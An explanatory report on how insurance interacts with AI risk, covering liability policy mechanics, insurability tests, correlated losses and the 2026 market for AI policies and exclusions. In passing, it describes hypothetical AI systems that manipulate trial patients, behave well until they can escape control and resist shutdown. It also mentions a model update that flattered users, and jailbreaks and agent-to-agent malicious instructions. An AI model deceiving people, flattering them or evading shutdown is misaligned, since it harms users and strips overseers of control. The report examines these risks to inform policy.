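# The mismatch between insurable AI losses and catastrophic AI risks

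## How insurers can influence safety, and the two kinds of AI harm

AI insurance protects businesses against losses that AI systems cause. It mostly pays for ordinary losses, such as when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, a model reproduces someone's copyrighted text, or a product performs worse than its seller promised. AI safety researchers worry more about systems that help someone kill thousands of people, or that act against human wishes when nobody can stop them. Insurers seldom cover these harms, and no insurer could pay for the worst of them.

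The gap matters because insurers also inspect their customers, set conditions and charge careless ones more, and some legal scholars hope this pressure will make AI companies safer. If it does, it will first affect the losses that insurers pay for. It is much less clear whether it will also make a catastrophe less likely.

### How a liability policy works

Liability insurance pays what its holder owes to other people. For example, a company that sells customer-service chatbots pays an insurer a yearly fee, called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay any damages if someone sues over the product. A request for that payment is called a claim. The policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and usually a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the company pays itself. Exclusions are the kinds of loss that the policy says it does not cover.

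Suppose the limit is $5 million and the deductible is $100,000. If a customer wins $400,000 in court, the company pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $300,000. If a customer wins $20 million, the insurer pays $5 million and the company owes the rest, which it may not be able to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) puts typical premiums for technology companies' professional liability cover at 0.3% to 3% of the limit, so this policy would cost between $15,000 and $150,000 a year.

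The insurer can afford the promise because it sells to many companies and expects only a few of them to claim in any year. It also buys reinsurance, in which another company takes a share of the losses in return for a share of the premiums. If reinsurers refuse a risk, most insurers will cover it only in small amounts, if at all.

Insurers can influence safety in these ways only if companies face the threat of a lawsuit. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company that does not expect to be liable for a harm has no reason to insure against it. They argue that a law requiring companies to buy cover would not fix this, because the policies would no longer reflect the real risk.

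### Moral hazard

Liability insurance once seemed almost immoral. Insurers brought it from Britain to the United States in the 1880s, selling it first to employers whose workers might sue them. By then, judges had worried for decades about people avoiding the cost of their own carelessness. *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) describes an 1873 Supreme Court case about common carriers that used contracts to escape liability for negligence. The Court quoted a New York judge who blamed such contracts for "increasing accidents". Within a generation, courts had accepted liability insurance and recognized that insurers could charge riskier customers more.

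An old worry about insurance, now known as moral hazard, is that customers have less reason to take care once an insurer bears their losses. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in 2003 that "when someone else pays the tab, the insured will take additional risks". Higher coverage limits make the problem worse because they leave the customer with less to lose.

An insurer improves safety overall only if it prevents more accidents than the insurance causes by making the company less careful. Suppose a company would have ten accidents a year without insurance. Once insured, it takes less care and would have thirteen, but the insurer's inspections reduce that to eleven. The inspections prevent two accidents, yet the company still has one more than it would have had without the policy. Trout calls a net gain in safety a "net regulatory effect", and measures it against what the courts, the market and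 the company's own self-interest would have achieved without insurance.

On his account, a net gain is possible only where something was already making the company too careless. The standard example is a judgment-proof company, which could not pay the full damages a court might award. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), describes an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer many times over, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll could be even higher. A premium that rises with the danger would make the company pay something for that danger every year, before anything goes wrong. But a company that will never pay for the harm has little reason to buy insurance, which is why Trout and Weil both want governments to require it.

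Insurers have less room to improve safety when the harms are small and fall on customers. A business whose product keeps failing loses buyers whether or not anyone sues, so it already has some of the incentive to fix the product that an insurer would add. On Trout's analysis, insurance can therefore add the least to safety for the losses that insurers cover most readily.

### Regulation by insurance

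The best-known argument that insurers can improve safety is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. It argues that private insurers can sometimes regulate risky behaviour better than government does, because they have better information and lose money when they get things wrong. A shorter version for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, explains insurers' incentives to reduce risk. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps more of it if there are fewer accidents. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from rivals.

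The tools are mostly old and familiar ones:

- Careful customers pay lower premiums, which puts a price on each precaution and leaves the customer to judge whether it is worth taking.
- A deductible keeps part of every loss with the customer.
- Insurers ask detailed questions before they sell a policy, and some inspect or monitor the customer afterwards.
- They turn some applicants away and make others adopt particular safeguards first.
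- Many coach their customers, as when pollution insurers send engineers to a landfill to advise on how to run it.
- The insurance industry has written safety standards of its own, including many of the American rules on fire prevention.
- Car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles.
- Insurers lobby for stricter law, as car insurers did for compulsory airbags.
- When a claim arrives, the insurer investigates it, and can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application.

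In 2022 Kenneth Abraham, the historian of liability insurance above, and Daniel Schwarcz, another law professor, criticized what they called the "regulation thesis". They accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but argue that most of these tools only undo harm that insurance itself causes, like the inspections that reduced accidents from thirteen to eleven. Competition also discourages insurers from spending money on safety. As Trout reports their argument, after an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival may offer that customer a lower price. The incentive is weaker still for the industry as a whole. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), argue that each insurer wants its own customers to be careful in the short term, while insurers as a group need risk to stay in business.

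Trout, though broadly hopeful, concedes a worse problem. A liability insurer loses money when its customer loses a lawsuit, and a customer can avoid losing lawsuits without avoiding accidents, for instance by destroying records that would have shown its negligence. An insurer may well pay for lawyers rather than safety measures if the lawyers cost less.

Abraham doubts that insurers make good regulators, but he thinks they can cover AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that policies naming AI losses will grow much as cyber insurance did, and that fears about whether AI liability is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Since insurers could cover AI without regulating it well, a thriving market in AI insurance would be very little evidence of safety.

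### Routine losses and catastrophic risks

A bank's chatbot tells a customer that she can close a savings account early without a penalty. She closes it and loses $600. This is a routine AI loss. It is limited in size, there will be many like it, and it is easy to prove because the transcript records the chatbot's answer and her statement shows the cost. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives other examples, such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) ordering unwanted supplies or transferring money incorrectly. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers have the data to price even some of these losses.

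Suppose someone uses an AI model to make a pathogen and releases it, killing five thousand people. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, damages would total $25 billion. Trout, who has talked to insurers about covering frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), expects the private market to fail somewhere past $500 million, a fiftieth of that total. A few of the largest technology companies could pay $25 billion. At the same rate, the million deaths in Weil's example would bring damages to $5 trillion, which nobody could pay.

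In this report, "catastrophic AI risk" means the chance of mass death or damage beyond what any company or insurer could pay for. Trout uses "catastrophic" for rare accidents costing more than $100 million, a sum that large insurers do pay. Evidence that insurers handle such accidents well may not apply to an attack that kills thousands.

Safety researchers worry about several dangers, which would affect insurers differently. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Weil imagines a system that has to recruit patients for a drug trial, has difficulty doing so honestly, and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system is misaligned, but the harm is small enough for a court to handle and the company can switch it off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down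 a system. Weil's example is a more cunning system that serves its users faithfully until it gets a chance to break free.

In mass-casualty misuse, a user wants to kill people and the developer's safeguards fail to stop him. The system may be doing exactly what he asks. Trout says that insurance can reduce only accidents, since nobody can buy cover for an attack he plans to commit: "Insurers will never replace the police." That is true of the attacker, but the victims' families may sue the developer, which did not plan the attack. Trout's own proposal would stop insurers from excluding chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms from a frontier developer's policy. An insurer could influence misuse only through the developer's safeguards.

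Some harms fall between the routine and the catastrophic. Suppose a popular coding model puts the same fault into the software of four thousand firms, and each firm loses $500,000. Each claim is ordinary, but together they total $2 billion in the same week. Insurers call these correlated losses, and they fear them because selling to more customers increases the risk instead of averaging it out. Such losses could ruin an insurer even if nobody is injured. Schwarcz and Wolff note that a few companies supply the models on which everyone else builds, so an incident with one model could affect many policyholders.

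### What routine cover might do to catastrophic risk

Insurance against routine losses might also make catastrophe less likely. A company that records what its AI agents do and can shut them down quickly will issue fewer mistaken refunds, and will be better able to respond if an agent turns out to be dangerous. But routine insurance might instead leave catastrophic risk unchanged, because insurers ask only for measures that prevent claims. It might even raise the risk by drawing money and engineers away from work on dangers that produce no claims until a catastrophe happens.

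Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, leans towards the view that insurers can improve AI safety. *Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022) presents insurance as a way to steer how AI companies behave, though its opening examples are a security robot that runs over a toddler and a chatbot that slanders someone, both well within the size of an ordinary policy. After interviewing underwriters and brokers, Lior expected insurers to play a "pivotal role" in how AI develops (*E/Insuring the AI Age*, 2025).

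Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do little to make most AI systems safer. They fear that insurers will instead demand "symbolic safeguards" that help a customer in court without changing the system.

Trout thinks that legally requiring many businesses to carry modest cover for everyday AI harms would do little if anything for safety, but that requiring a few frontier developers to carry large policies for named catastrophes could do a lot. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. The company did not fund the article, but it has an interest in people believing that insurance makes AI safer. His criticism of broad everyday cover is more persuasive because it goes against that interest.

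Weil wants frontier developers to carry insurance that grows with the dangerous capabilities of their models, and he has also stated the diversion worry most directly. In the discussion of his 2024 post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he conceded a "potential Goodhart problem", named for the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Companies that fear lawsuits might work hard to eliminate warning shots, the small incidents that reveal a larger danger, while doing very little about the danger itself. He proposes adding the heaviest extra damages where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have made the large one less likely, which would require someone to work out which small harms meet that condition.

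## Why some AI harms can be insured and others cannot

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent a harm only if it has agreed to pay for it, and there are many harms it will not agree to pay for. In 1982 Baruch Berliner published a list of conditions that a risk must meet before a private company can cover it, and writers on insurance still use it. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, count nine conditions, down to whether the law allows the cover at all. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, count eight and reduce them to six tests for AI:

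- Chance: the loss happens by accident, at a time the customer does not choose.
- Measurability: the insurer can estimate how likely the loss is and how much it would cost.
- Independence: one customer's loss does not make another's more likely, so claims average out over many policies.
- Bounded size: there is a ceiling on the largest possible loss.
- Affordable price: some premium is high enough for the insurer and low enough for the customer.
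- No intent: the customer did not cause the loss on purpose, and insurance has not made it too careless.

A risk can partly meet a criterion for insurability, and bold insurers will accept some risks that cautious ones refuse. Berliner's original list of criteria was less favorable to rare disasters because he thought losses had to be frequent. Biener and Eling instead focus on the number of customers in the pool, and point out that very frequent losses are expensive to insure because insurers must process every claim. Under their version, rare disasters can be insurable if many separate customers face them, but there are too few frontier developers for this to help much.

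### A wrong answer and a shared model

Hallucination, in which an AI system states something false as fact, passes all six tests of insurability in Leung and colleagues' table. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy, and a tribunal made the airline honour it. Nobody could have predicted which passenger would get the false answer, and the airline did not intend its chatbot to mislead anyone. The loss was small, and the error did not cause other companies' chatbots to fail. Several insurers already quote prices for this kind of loss, which Leung and colleagues take as evidence that a workable price exists.

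The pass for measurability looks generous, because no insurer that sells AI cover has published a full record of its claims, as Leung and colleagues acknowledge, and some have sold it for less than two years. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to fill the gap with public data in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from AIUC with co-authors at insurers and AI companies. From 2023 to 2025 their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by around 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, but they also think the worst incidents are getting worse. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search feature, which allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

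Dependence on one foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products, does much worse. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. In Leung and colleagues' table, this risk passes on chance, and also on intent because customers do not control what the provider does. It partly passes on measurability because providers publish accounts of past failures, but there have been too few failures to give a reliable rate. It fails on independence, bounded size and price.

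Chatbots at different companies may make independent mistakes, but if they share a provider, a change to its model can cause them all to fail at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and withdrew the change a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. Any one complaint about such a change might look like a routine claim, but many customers could claim in the same week, and a policy limit caps only what the insurer owes each of them.

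Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a provider's failure might do less damage than this suggests. Providers run several families of models with different faults, and most companies that build on these models keep a rival provider's model ready as a backup. The backup should help when a model goes offline, but it would help much less if the model stayed online and gave subtly wrong answers for a month before anyone noticed.

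### Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse

Leung and colleagues' table scores eight perils but omits loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. The last two columns below use their tests to score a frontier developer's liability for those two harms, but Leung and colleagues did not assign these scores.

| Test | Hallucination | Dependence on one model | Loss of control | Mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
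| Chance | Pass | Pass | Partly | Partly |
| Measurability | Pass | Partly | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Partly |
| Bounded size | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Affordable price | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No intent | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Loss of control would be an accident from the developer's point of view, but it might not happen at random as a storm does. A misaligned system could behave well until it had a chance to escape, as in Weil's example. The insurer would then have years of records of good conduct before the disaster, so more data would not necessarily give a better estimate of the risk. The losses also would not be independent, because every copy of a model has the same training and probably the same aims, so if one copy resists being shut down, the others may too.

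Even though the developer did not intend the harm, it might still have to argue with its insurer over coverage. Trout and colleagues find that traditional policies do not adequately specify whether existing exclusions apply when an AI agent deceives people or causes harm against its developer's wishes.

In mass-casualty misuse, the attacker picks the moment and looks for the weakest safeguard, so the number of past attacks is a poor guide to the next one. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, as they have with cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are hard to price partly because insurance can attract them. Some scholars find that ransomware became more profitable because insurers paid the ransoms. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people gains nothing from the developer's insurance policy, so this problem mostly disappears, but a determined attacker's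 actions are still just as hard to predict.

It is less clear whether losses from misuse are independent of one another. One attack might produce claims against only one developer, but a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, can spread online and work on several companies' models. The damage from a pathogen also has no obvious limit. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct, health-related losses in the United States alone.

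An insurer could still sell a developer a small policy, such as $50 million of cover against loss of control, and know the most it would have to pay. But the limit would leave nearly all of the harm with the victims and change which harms the insurer has a reason to prevent.

### What the insurer saves by preventing a harm

Leaving the deductible aside, an insurer can expect to pay this much each year on a policy:

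expected payout = probability of a covered, legally attributable loss × the smaller of the loss and the policy limit

"Covered" means no exclusion applies. "Legally attributable" means the victims can show in court that the policyholder is responsible, or make a strong enough case to get a settlement. If either condition fails, the insurer pays nothing, no matter how severe the harm is.

Suppose a company has an insurance policy with a $50 million limit. Each year it has a 2% chance of a routine loss of $5 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the company is liable for both harms and that the policy covers both.

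| | Routine loss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost to society | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Expected yearly payout by the insurer | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Society's yearly saving if the probability halves | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Insurer's yearly saving if the probability halves | $50,000 | $25,000, or nothing if the policy excludes it |

Society gains a thousand times as much from halving the chance of the catastrophe as from halving the chance of the routine loss, while the insurer gains only half as much from the first as from the second. If a safeguard cost $1 million a year and halved the chance of the catastrophe, society would gain fifty times what it spent, but the insurer would have no financial reason to ask for it.

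Raising the limit to $500 million would help, because the insurer would then save $250,000 a year by halving the chance of the catastrophe. That is five times what it would save on the routine loss, but still only 0.5% of what society would save.

The limit also means that the insurer does not benefit when a catastrophe gets smaller but still exceeds the limit. If better emergency planning cut the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion, the insurer would still owe $50 million. *Insurance and Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1995) describes a related problem with customers' incentives. Ordinary policies make customers pay a large share of small losses but little extra as a loss grows, so they work badly when customers can trade the probability of a loss against its size.

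An AI company could trade frequent, smaller losses for rarer, larger ones by replacing several models with one that it has tested more heavily. If this turned a 10% yearly chance of a $50 million loss into a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion loss, society's expected cost would rise from $5 million to $50 million a year. But if the insurance policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer's expected yearly payout would fall from $5 million to $500,000, so the insurer might well lower the premium.

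### Losses that arrive together

These calculations treat each policy separately, but an insurer also has to survive its worst year. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years.

An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim, will pay an average of ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, the yearly total is seldom far from that average, and a 1-in-200 bad year brings about 19 claims, or $190 million.

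If all the claims have one common cause, such as a fault in a model that every customer uses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 customers claim at once. The average payout is still $100 million a year. But the bad year comes more often than once in 200 years, so the insurer has to be ready to pay $10 billion.

Cover costs far more when claims share a common cause, because the insurer must hold more capital. If investors want a 10% yearly return on the capital held beyond expected claims, that adds about $9,000 to each premium when claims are independent and $990,000 when they have a common cause. Before overheads, the premium for $10 million of cover would rise from around $109,000 to $1.09 million. Few customers would pay the higher premium, which is about 11% of the limit, when technology companies typically pay 0.3% to 3% for professional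 liability cover.

Selling more policies would make this worse, because another thousand customers using the same model would raise the loss in the bad year to $20 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, said insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers at once.

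AI companies share cloud providers as well as models. Trout and colleagues note that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another, though none has yet caused a major loss. Agents that react to each other could set off a spiral, as trading programs have in stock market crashes. A court ruling can make thousands of companies liable on the same day. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

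For now, insurers mostly protect themselves by excluding large-scale failures at model providers and by keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. These measures also leave insurers with less reason to study shared faults or press anyone to fix them.

### What a clean record can show

Insurers usually estimate the chance of a loss from past claims, which works well for losses that happen often. If a thousand companies run chatbots for three years and sixty of them have to pay for a serious error, the insurer can estimate the yearly risk for each company at around 2%.

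Insurers need far more data to price rare events. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 years. So 3,000 years without a loss would let an insurer say, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. But the insurer could not tell whether the true figure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected cost would be $100 million a year at the higher rate and $1 million at the lower.

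An insurer can collect 3,000 company-years of experience by watching 1,000 companies for three years, but only if their risks are independent. If the disaster would come from an AI model they all use, the insurer has in effect watched one risk for three years. After three years without a disaster, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual probability above 63%.

The calculations also depend on future systems resembling past ones. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, systems at the end of a three-year record can handle tasks about 500 times as long as systems at its start could. An early model's inability to help anyone make a weapon is therefore little evidence about what a much more capable successor could do.

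The history of nuclear power suggests that insurers can price a risk without a stable historical record of damages, although AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* argues that they need one. Trout and colleagues recount that early nuclear insurers had very little data, yet estimated that a serious reactor incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Trout and colleagues think the insurers did better partly because they employed engineers and inspected the plants.

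AI insurers could try to learn from tests and inspections in the same way, but AI changes much faster than reactors did. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing, deploying and learning from an AI agent takes about eight months, compared with roughly fifty years for a nuclear plant. They see the short cycle as an advantage because insurers can learn faster. However, it also gives insurers less time to use what they learn before the technology changes again.

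### How much cover exists

Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, insurers would not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. Trout estimated that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, so a company has to combine several to reach that limit. The limit applies to risks that insurers know well. For frontier AI, he expects the private market to fail above $500 million.

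In 2023 American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus, their assets minus what they owe, of about $1.1 trillion. This money is not reserved for AI disasters, since it backs the industry's policies on cars, houses and factories, which Trout roughly estimates provide $30 trillion to $45 trillion of coverage.

Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which one AI catastrophe causes about $100 billion in direct damages. They fear the wider economy could then lose several trillion dollars as insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business) describes the $100 billion as a risk scenario rather than a forecast. According to *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS), some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to promote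 new insurance products.

Still, disasters of that size do happen. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. If an AI catastrophe caused $100 billion in damage, the loss would be five times the most cover Trout thinks any company can buy, and 2,000 times the $50 million limit in the earlier example. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion, and they want governments to take on much of this risk.

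### Companies that cannot pay, and claims that nobody can make

A company's assets limit what it can lose, much as a policy limit does for its insurer. Suppose a developer with $30 billion in assets faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. If it happens, the developer loses $30 billion and the victims go uncompensated for the other $70 billion. Halving the chance saves the developer $15 million a year on average, while society saves $50 million. Halving the damage saves the developer nothing, because $50 billion would still bankrupt it.

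Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including one on oil drilling, as strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take less care. He also notes that a company near bankruptcy may spend more on safety than it otherwise would, since the money might go to its victims anyway. But this effect is weaker for rarer accidents, so it does little to offset the lack of care about catastrophes.

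Insurance can correct judgment-proofness only up to the policy limit. With a $50 million policy, the developer in the example might save $25,000 a year in premiums by halving the chance of catastrophe, which is trivial beside the $15 million it already stands to save. For a startup with $20 million in assets, halving the chance is worth only $10,000 without insurance, so a $25,000 cut in its premium would more than triple its incentive. Trout similarly expects insurers to do little about judgment-proofness at the largest developers but to reduce it reliably at smaller ones.

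Insurers can be judgment-proof too. If an insurer has $5 billion and a shared fault produces $10 billion in claims, it goes bankrupt and half of the money owed goes unpaid. Its owners would lose no more if the claims came to $100 billion. Capital rules are meant to prevent this, but they typically require an insurer to hold only enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, and the catastrophe in these examples is expected once in 1,000 years.

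Insurance pays out only if someone survives to make a claim and the insurer still exists to pay it, so it would pay nothing after human extinction. Higher coverage limits, better data, or a law that made the developer fully liable would not change this.

Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but he thinks insurance might still make it less likely. Preventing survivable catastrophes should help prevent extinction to the extent that they have the same causes. This seems plausible for some safeguards. Controls that stop an AI system from copying itself to outside computers could prevent both a large cybercrime and a permanent loss of control. But a filter that stops users from asking how to make a toxin would do very little about a system that escapes on its own.

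## What AI insurance covers and excludes in 2026

### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold insurance for AI since 2018. Its product, aiSure, backs guarantees about how well a model works. Suppose a company sells banks a model that spots fraudulent payments, and guarantees that it will catch 95% of them. Criminals change their methods, and a year later the model catches only 88%. The company then owes the banks compensation, which Munich Re covers. Nobody has to prove carelessness, because both sides can check the figure.

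Engineers call this gradual decline model drift, and Munich Re advertises aiSure mainly as cover for it. Leung and colleagues, who compared insurers' public materials up to May 2026, note that the premium rises as the model is used more and that each guarantee has its own cap. Munich Re also gets regular reports, so it should notice early if many guarantees begin to fail together.

Most of the newer products are liability policies. Start-ups sell several of them as managing general agents, meaning the start-up designs the policy and chooses the customers, while established insurers, many of them at the Lloyd's of London market, provide the capital. An AIUC employee, writing for the legal research institute LawAI, describes the market as "frothing with start-ups".

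Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 with Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer, and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The policy covers claims over a model's errors or an AI agent's failures. AIUC, Trout's employer, launched publicly in July 2025 and offers up to $50 million of cover for claims over an agent's false statements, copyright infringement or leaks of private data. It ties this cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Testudo began underwriting in January 2026 and targets mid-sized businesses.

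These limits suit losses such as a lost contract or a data leak. At $5 million per death, Armilla's limit would compensate the families of five people, and AIUC's would compensate the families of ten.

Other insurers cover narrower types of loss. In December 2025, Coalition, which mainly sells cyber insurance, added cover for the cost of responding to a deepfake, a fake video or recording of a real person. Apollo, another Lloyd's insurer, covers autonomous machines, and in March 2026 it announced a programme with the broker Marsh to insure Uber's driverless rides.

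Insurers say that nine of the products Leung and colleagues studied cover copyright claims. The only other threat with as many products is an attack that fools a model into accepting something it should reject, such as a forged identity document. Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC, which already insured businesses against intellectual property disputes, have extended those policies to AI and offer to pay for the customer's legal defence.

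### Old policies and new exclusions

A company that buys none of these products may still have some cover for AI losses through policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. Insurers call it silent AI exposure when a policy neither clearly covers a loss nor clearly excludes it. The idea comes from cyber insurance. After the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world in 2017, insurers found that they might have to pay for cyberattacks under policies that never mentioned them. Lloyd's then told its insurers to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly.

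A fraud at the engineering firm Arup shows how one AI loss can be split between several insurance policies. In 2024 criminals cloned the face and voice of a senior executive for a video call, and Arup's Hong Kong office sent them $25 million. For a fraud like this, a policy such as Coalition's would pay the cost of responding to the fake video. Recovering the $25 million would depend on the wording of the company's crime insurance, which may require that the criminals deceived an employee "directly". Leung and colleagues find that insurers have not settled whether deception by a synthetic executive counts as direct.

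Many insurers are now removing this uncertainty by excluding AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional clauses that took effect on 1 January 2026 and let insurers exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. General liability is the basic business policy that normally pays when a company injures a member of the public or damages someone's property.

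The phrase could apply broadly. For example, if a delivery firm uses a chatbot to schedule its drivers and an overtired driver hits a pedestrian, a court might decide that the injury arose out of the driver's mistake or out of the schedule. If it chose the schedule, the firm could lose its cover for an accident that most people would not consider an AI accident.

W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, went further and filed what the industry calls an absolute exclusion with regulators in late 2025. It applies to policies that protect company directors, professional advisers and pension fund managers. A separate Berkley exclusion for general liability and other policies bars claims over the use, deployment or development of AI. AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia have also filed AI exclusions. Some insurers of architects and engineers now exclude drawings, specifications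 and code produced by AI, citing research on how often models fabricate information.

An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask how safely its customers use it. The exclusions may push some of those customers towards Armilla or AIUC, which do ask. They may also put some businesses off using AI, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns. But exclusions in the policies of businesses that use AI, such as architects, put very little pressure on the companies that train frontier models.

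### Counting what insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues tried to measure where the market stands by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. That gives 1,430 pairs. Three people judged each pair separately, with language models helping to find and check the sources, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They marked each pair in one of four ways:

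- affirmative, if the insurer's public materials name the threat or describe cover broad enough to include it
- silent, if the wording leaves the answer open
- excluded
- no public position

Insurers had taken no public position on 969 of the pairs, about two-thirds. Of the other 461, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded. The totals for individual products and exclusions vary widely.

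| Product or exclusion | Threats out of 55 |
|---|---|
| AIUC liability | 44 covered |
| Coalition's cyber policy with AI wording | 41 covered |
| Armilla liability | 30 covered |
| Testudo liability | 22 covered |
| Apollo autonomous systems | 16 covered |
| Munich Re aiSure | 12 covered |
| W. R. Berkley's absolute exclusion | 39 excluded |
| Exclusions for architects and engineers | 33 excluded |
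| Verisk's generative AI clauses | 3 excluded |

Leung and colleagues count a threat as covered if the insurer publicly claims to cover it. A mention of hallucination on a product page is enough, even if the contract removes most of that cover. They did not examine signed contracts, and they call their affirmative share an upper bound. This method favours companies that advertise broadly. AIUC may sell the widest policy on the market, but its count of 44 threats could also result from broad advertising alone.

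The count may also understate exclusions under Verisk's clauses. Leung and colleagues included only the three threats that the published wording directly captures, and they warn that a court could read "arising out of" much more broadly. If Verisk's clauses excluded as many threats as Berkley's, and the extra 36 came from pairs that are now blank, the affirmative share would drop to 48.9% and the excluded share would rise to 25.6%. The finding that covered pairs outnumber all others combined is therefore not very secure. The broader finding that some insurers are moving into AI while others are leaving holds either way.

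The 52.7% figure counts threats and doesn't measure how much of AI risk insurers cover. It gives a threat that costs $600 the same weight as one that costs $600 million, and ignores how much each policy would pay. It also depends on how finely the list divides threats. Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack a model) appears twice, once as direct and once as indirect, although the two almost always go together for insurance purposes. The list also has ten entries for weaknesses in the add-on "skills" that people install in AI agents.

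The frequency of incidents does not explain well what insurers cover. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Insurers claimed to cover model drift in seven products, but the researchers found no incidents of it. Three products claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Some of this mismatch may come from the records, since a model that slowly gets worse is more likely to lead to a private contract dispute than a news report. But it suggests that insurers start with losses they know how to define and measure, whether or not those losses are the most common.

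### Where catastrophic harm falls

None of the 55 threats is a biological weapon, a mass-casualty attack or a loss of human control. The nearest entries are "rogue agents" and "AI offensive operations". Leung and colleagues took most of their list from catalogues that OWASP and MITRE publish for people who defend computer systems. Those catalogues sort threats by how a system fails, so failures under the same entry can cause very different amounts of harm. A rogue agent might delete a customer database, or copy itself to outside computers and resist every attempt to stop it. A user might jailbreak a model to get a rude poem or instructions for making a pathogen.

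The omission is poor evidence that insurers exclude these harms, because nobody checked. It is better evidence of what people in the market look at when they compare policies. A broker could use the list to go through a client's cover line by line without being prompted to consider what happens if the client's model helps to kill five thousand people.

The wording of a policy that covers rogue agents or jailbreaks might also cover a catastrophe. Whether the insurer would have to pay depends partly on exclusions much older than generative AI. Standard American liability policies exclude most nuclear accidents, which have their own insurance system, and most commercial policies exclude war. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Cyber policies also commonly exclude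 failures of the power grid, telephone networks and the wider internet, because one failure could produce claims from nearly every customer.

Together these clauses exclude many of the disasters in which AI might play a part. If AI agents helped a hostile government shut down a region's electricity for two weeks, a cyber insurer could cite both the infrastructure clause and the war clause to deny claims.

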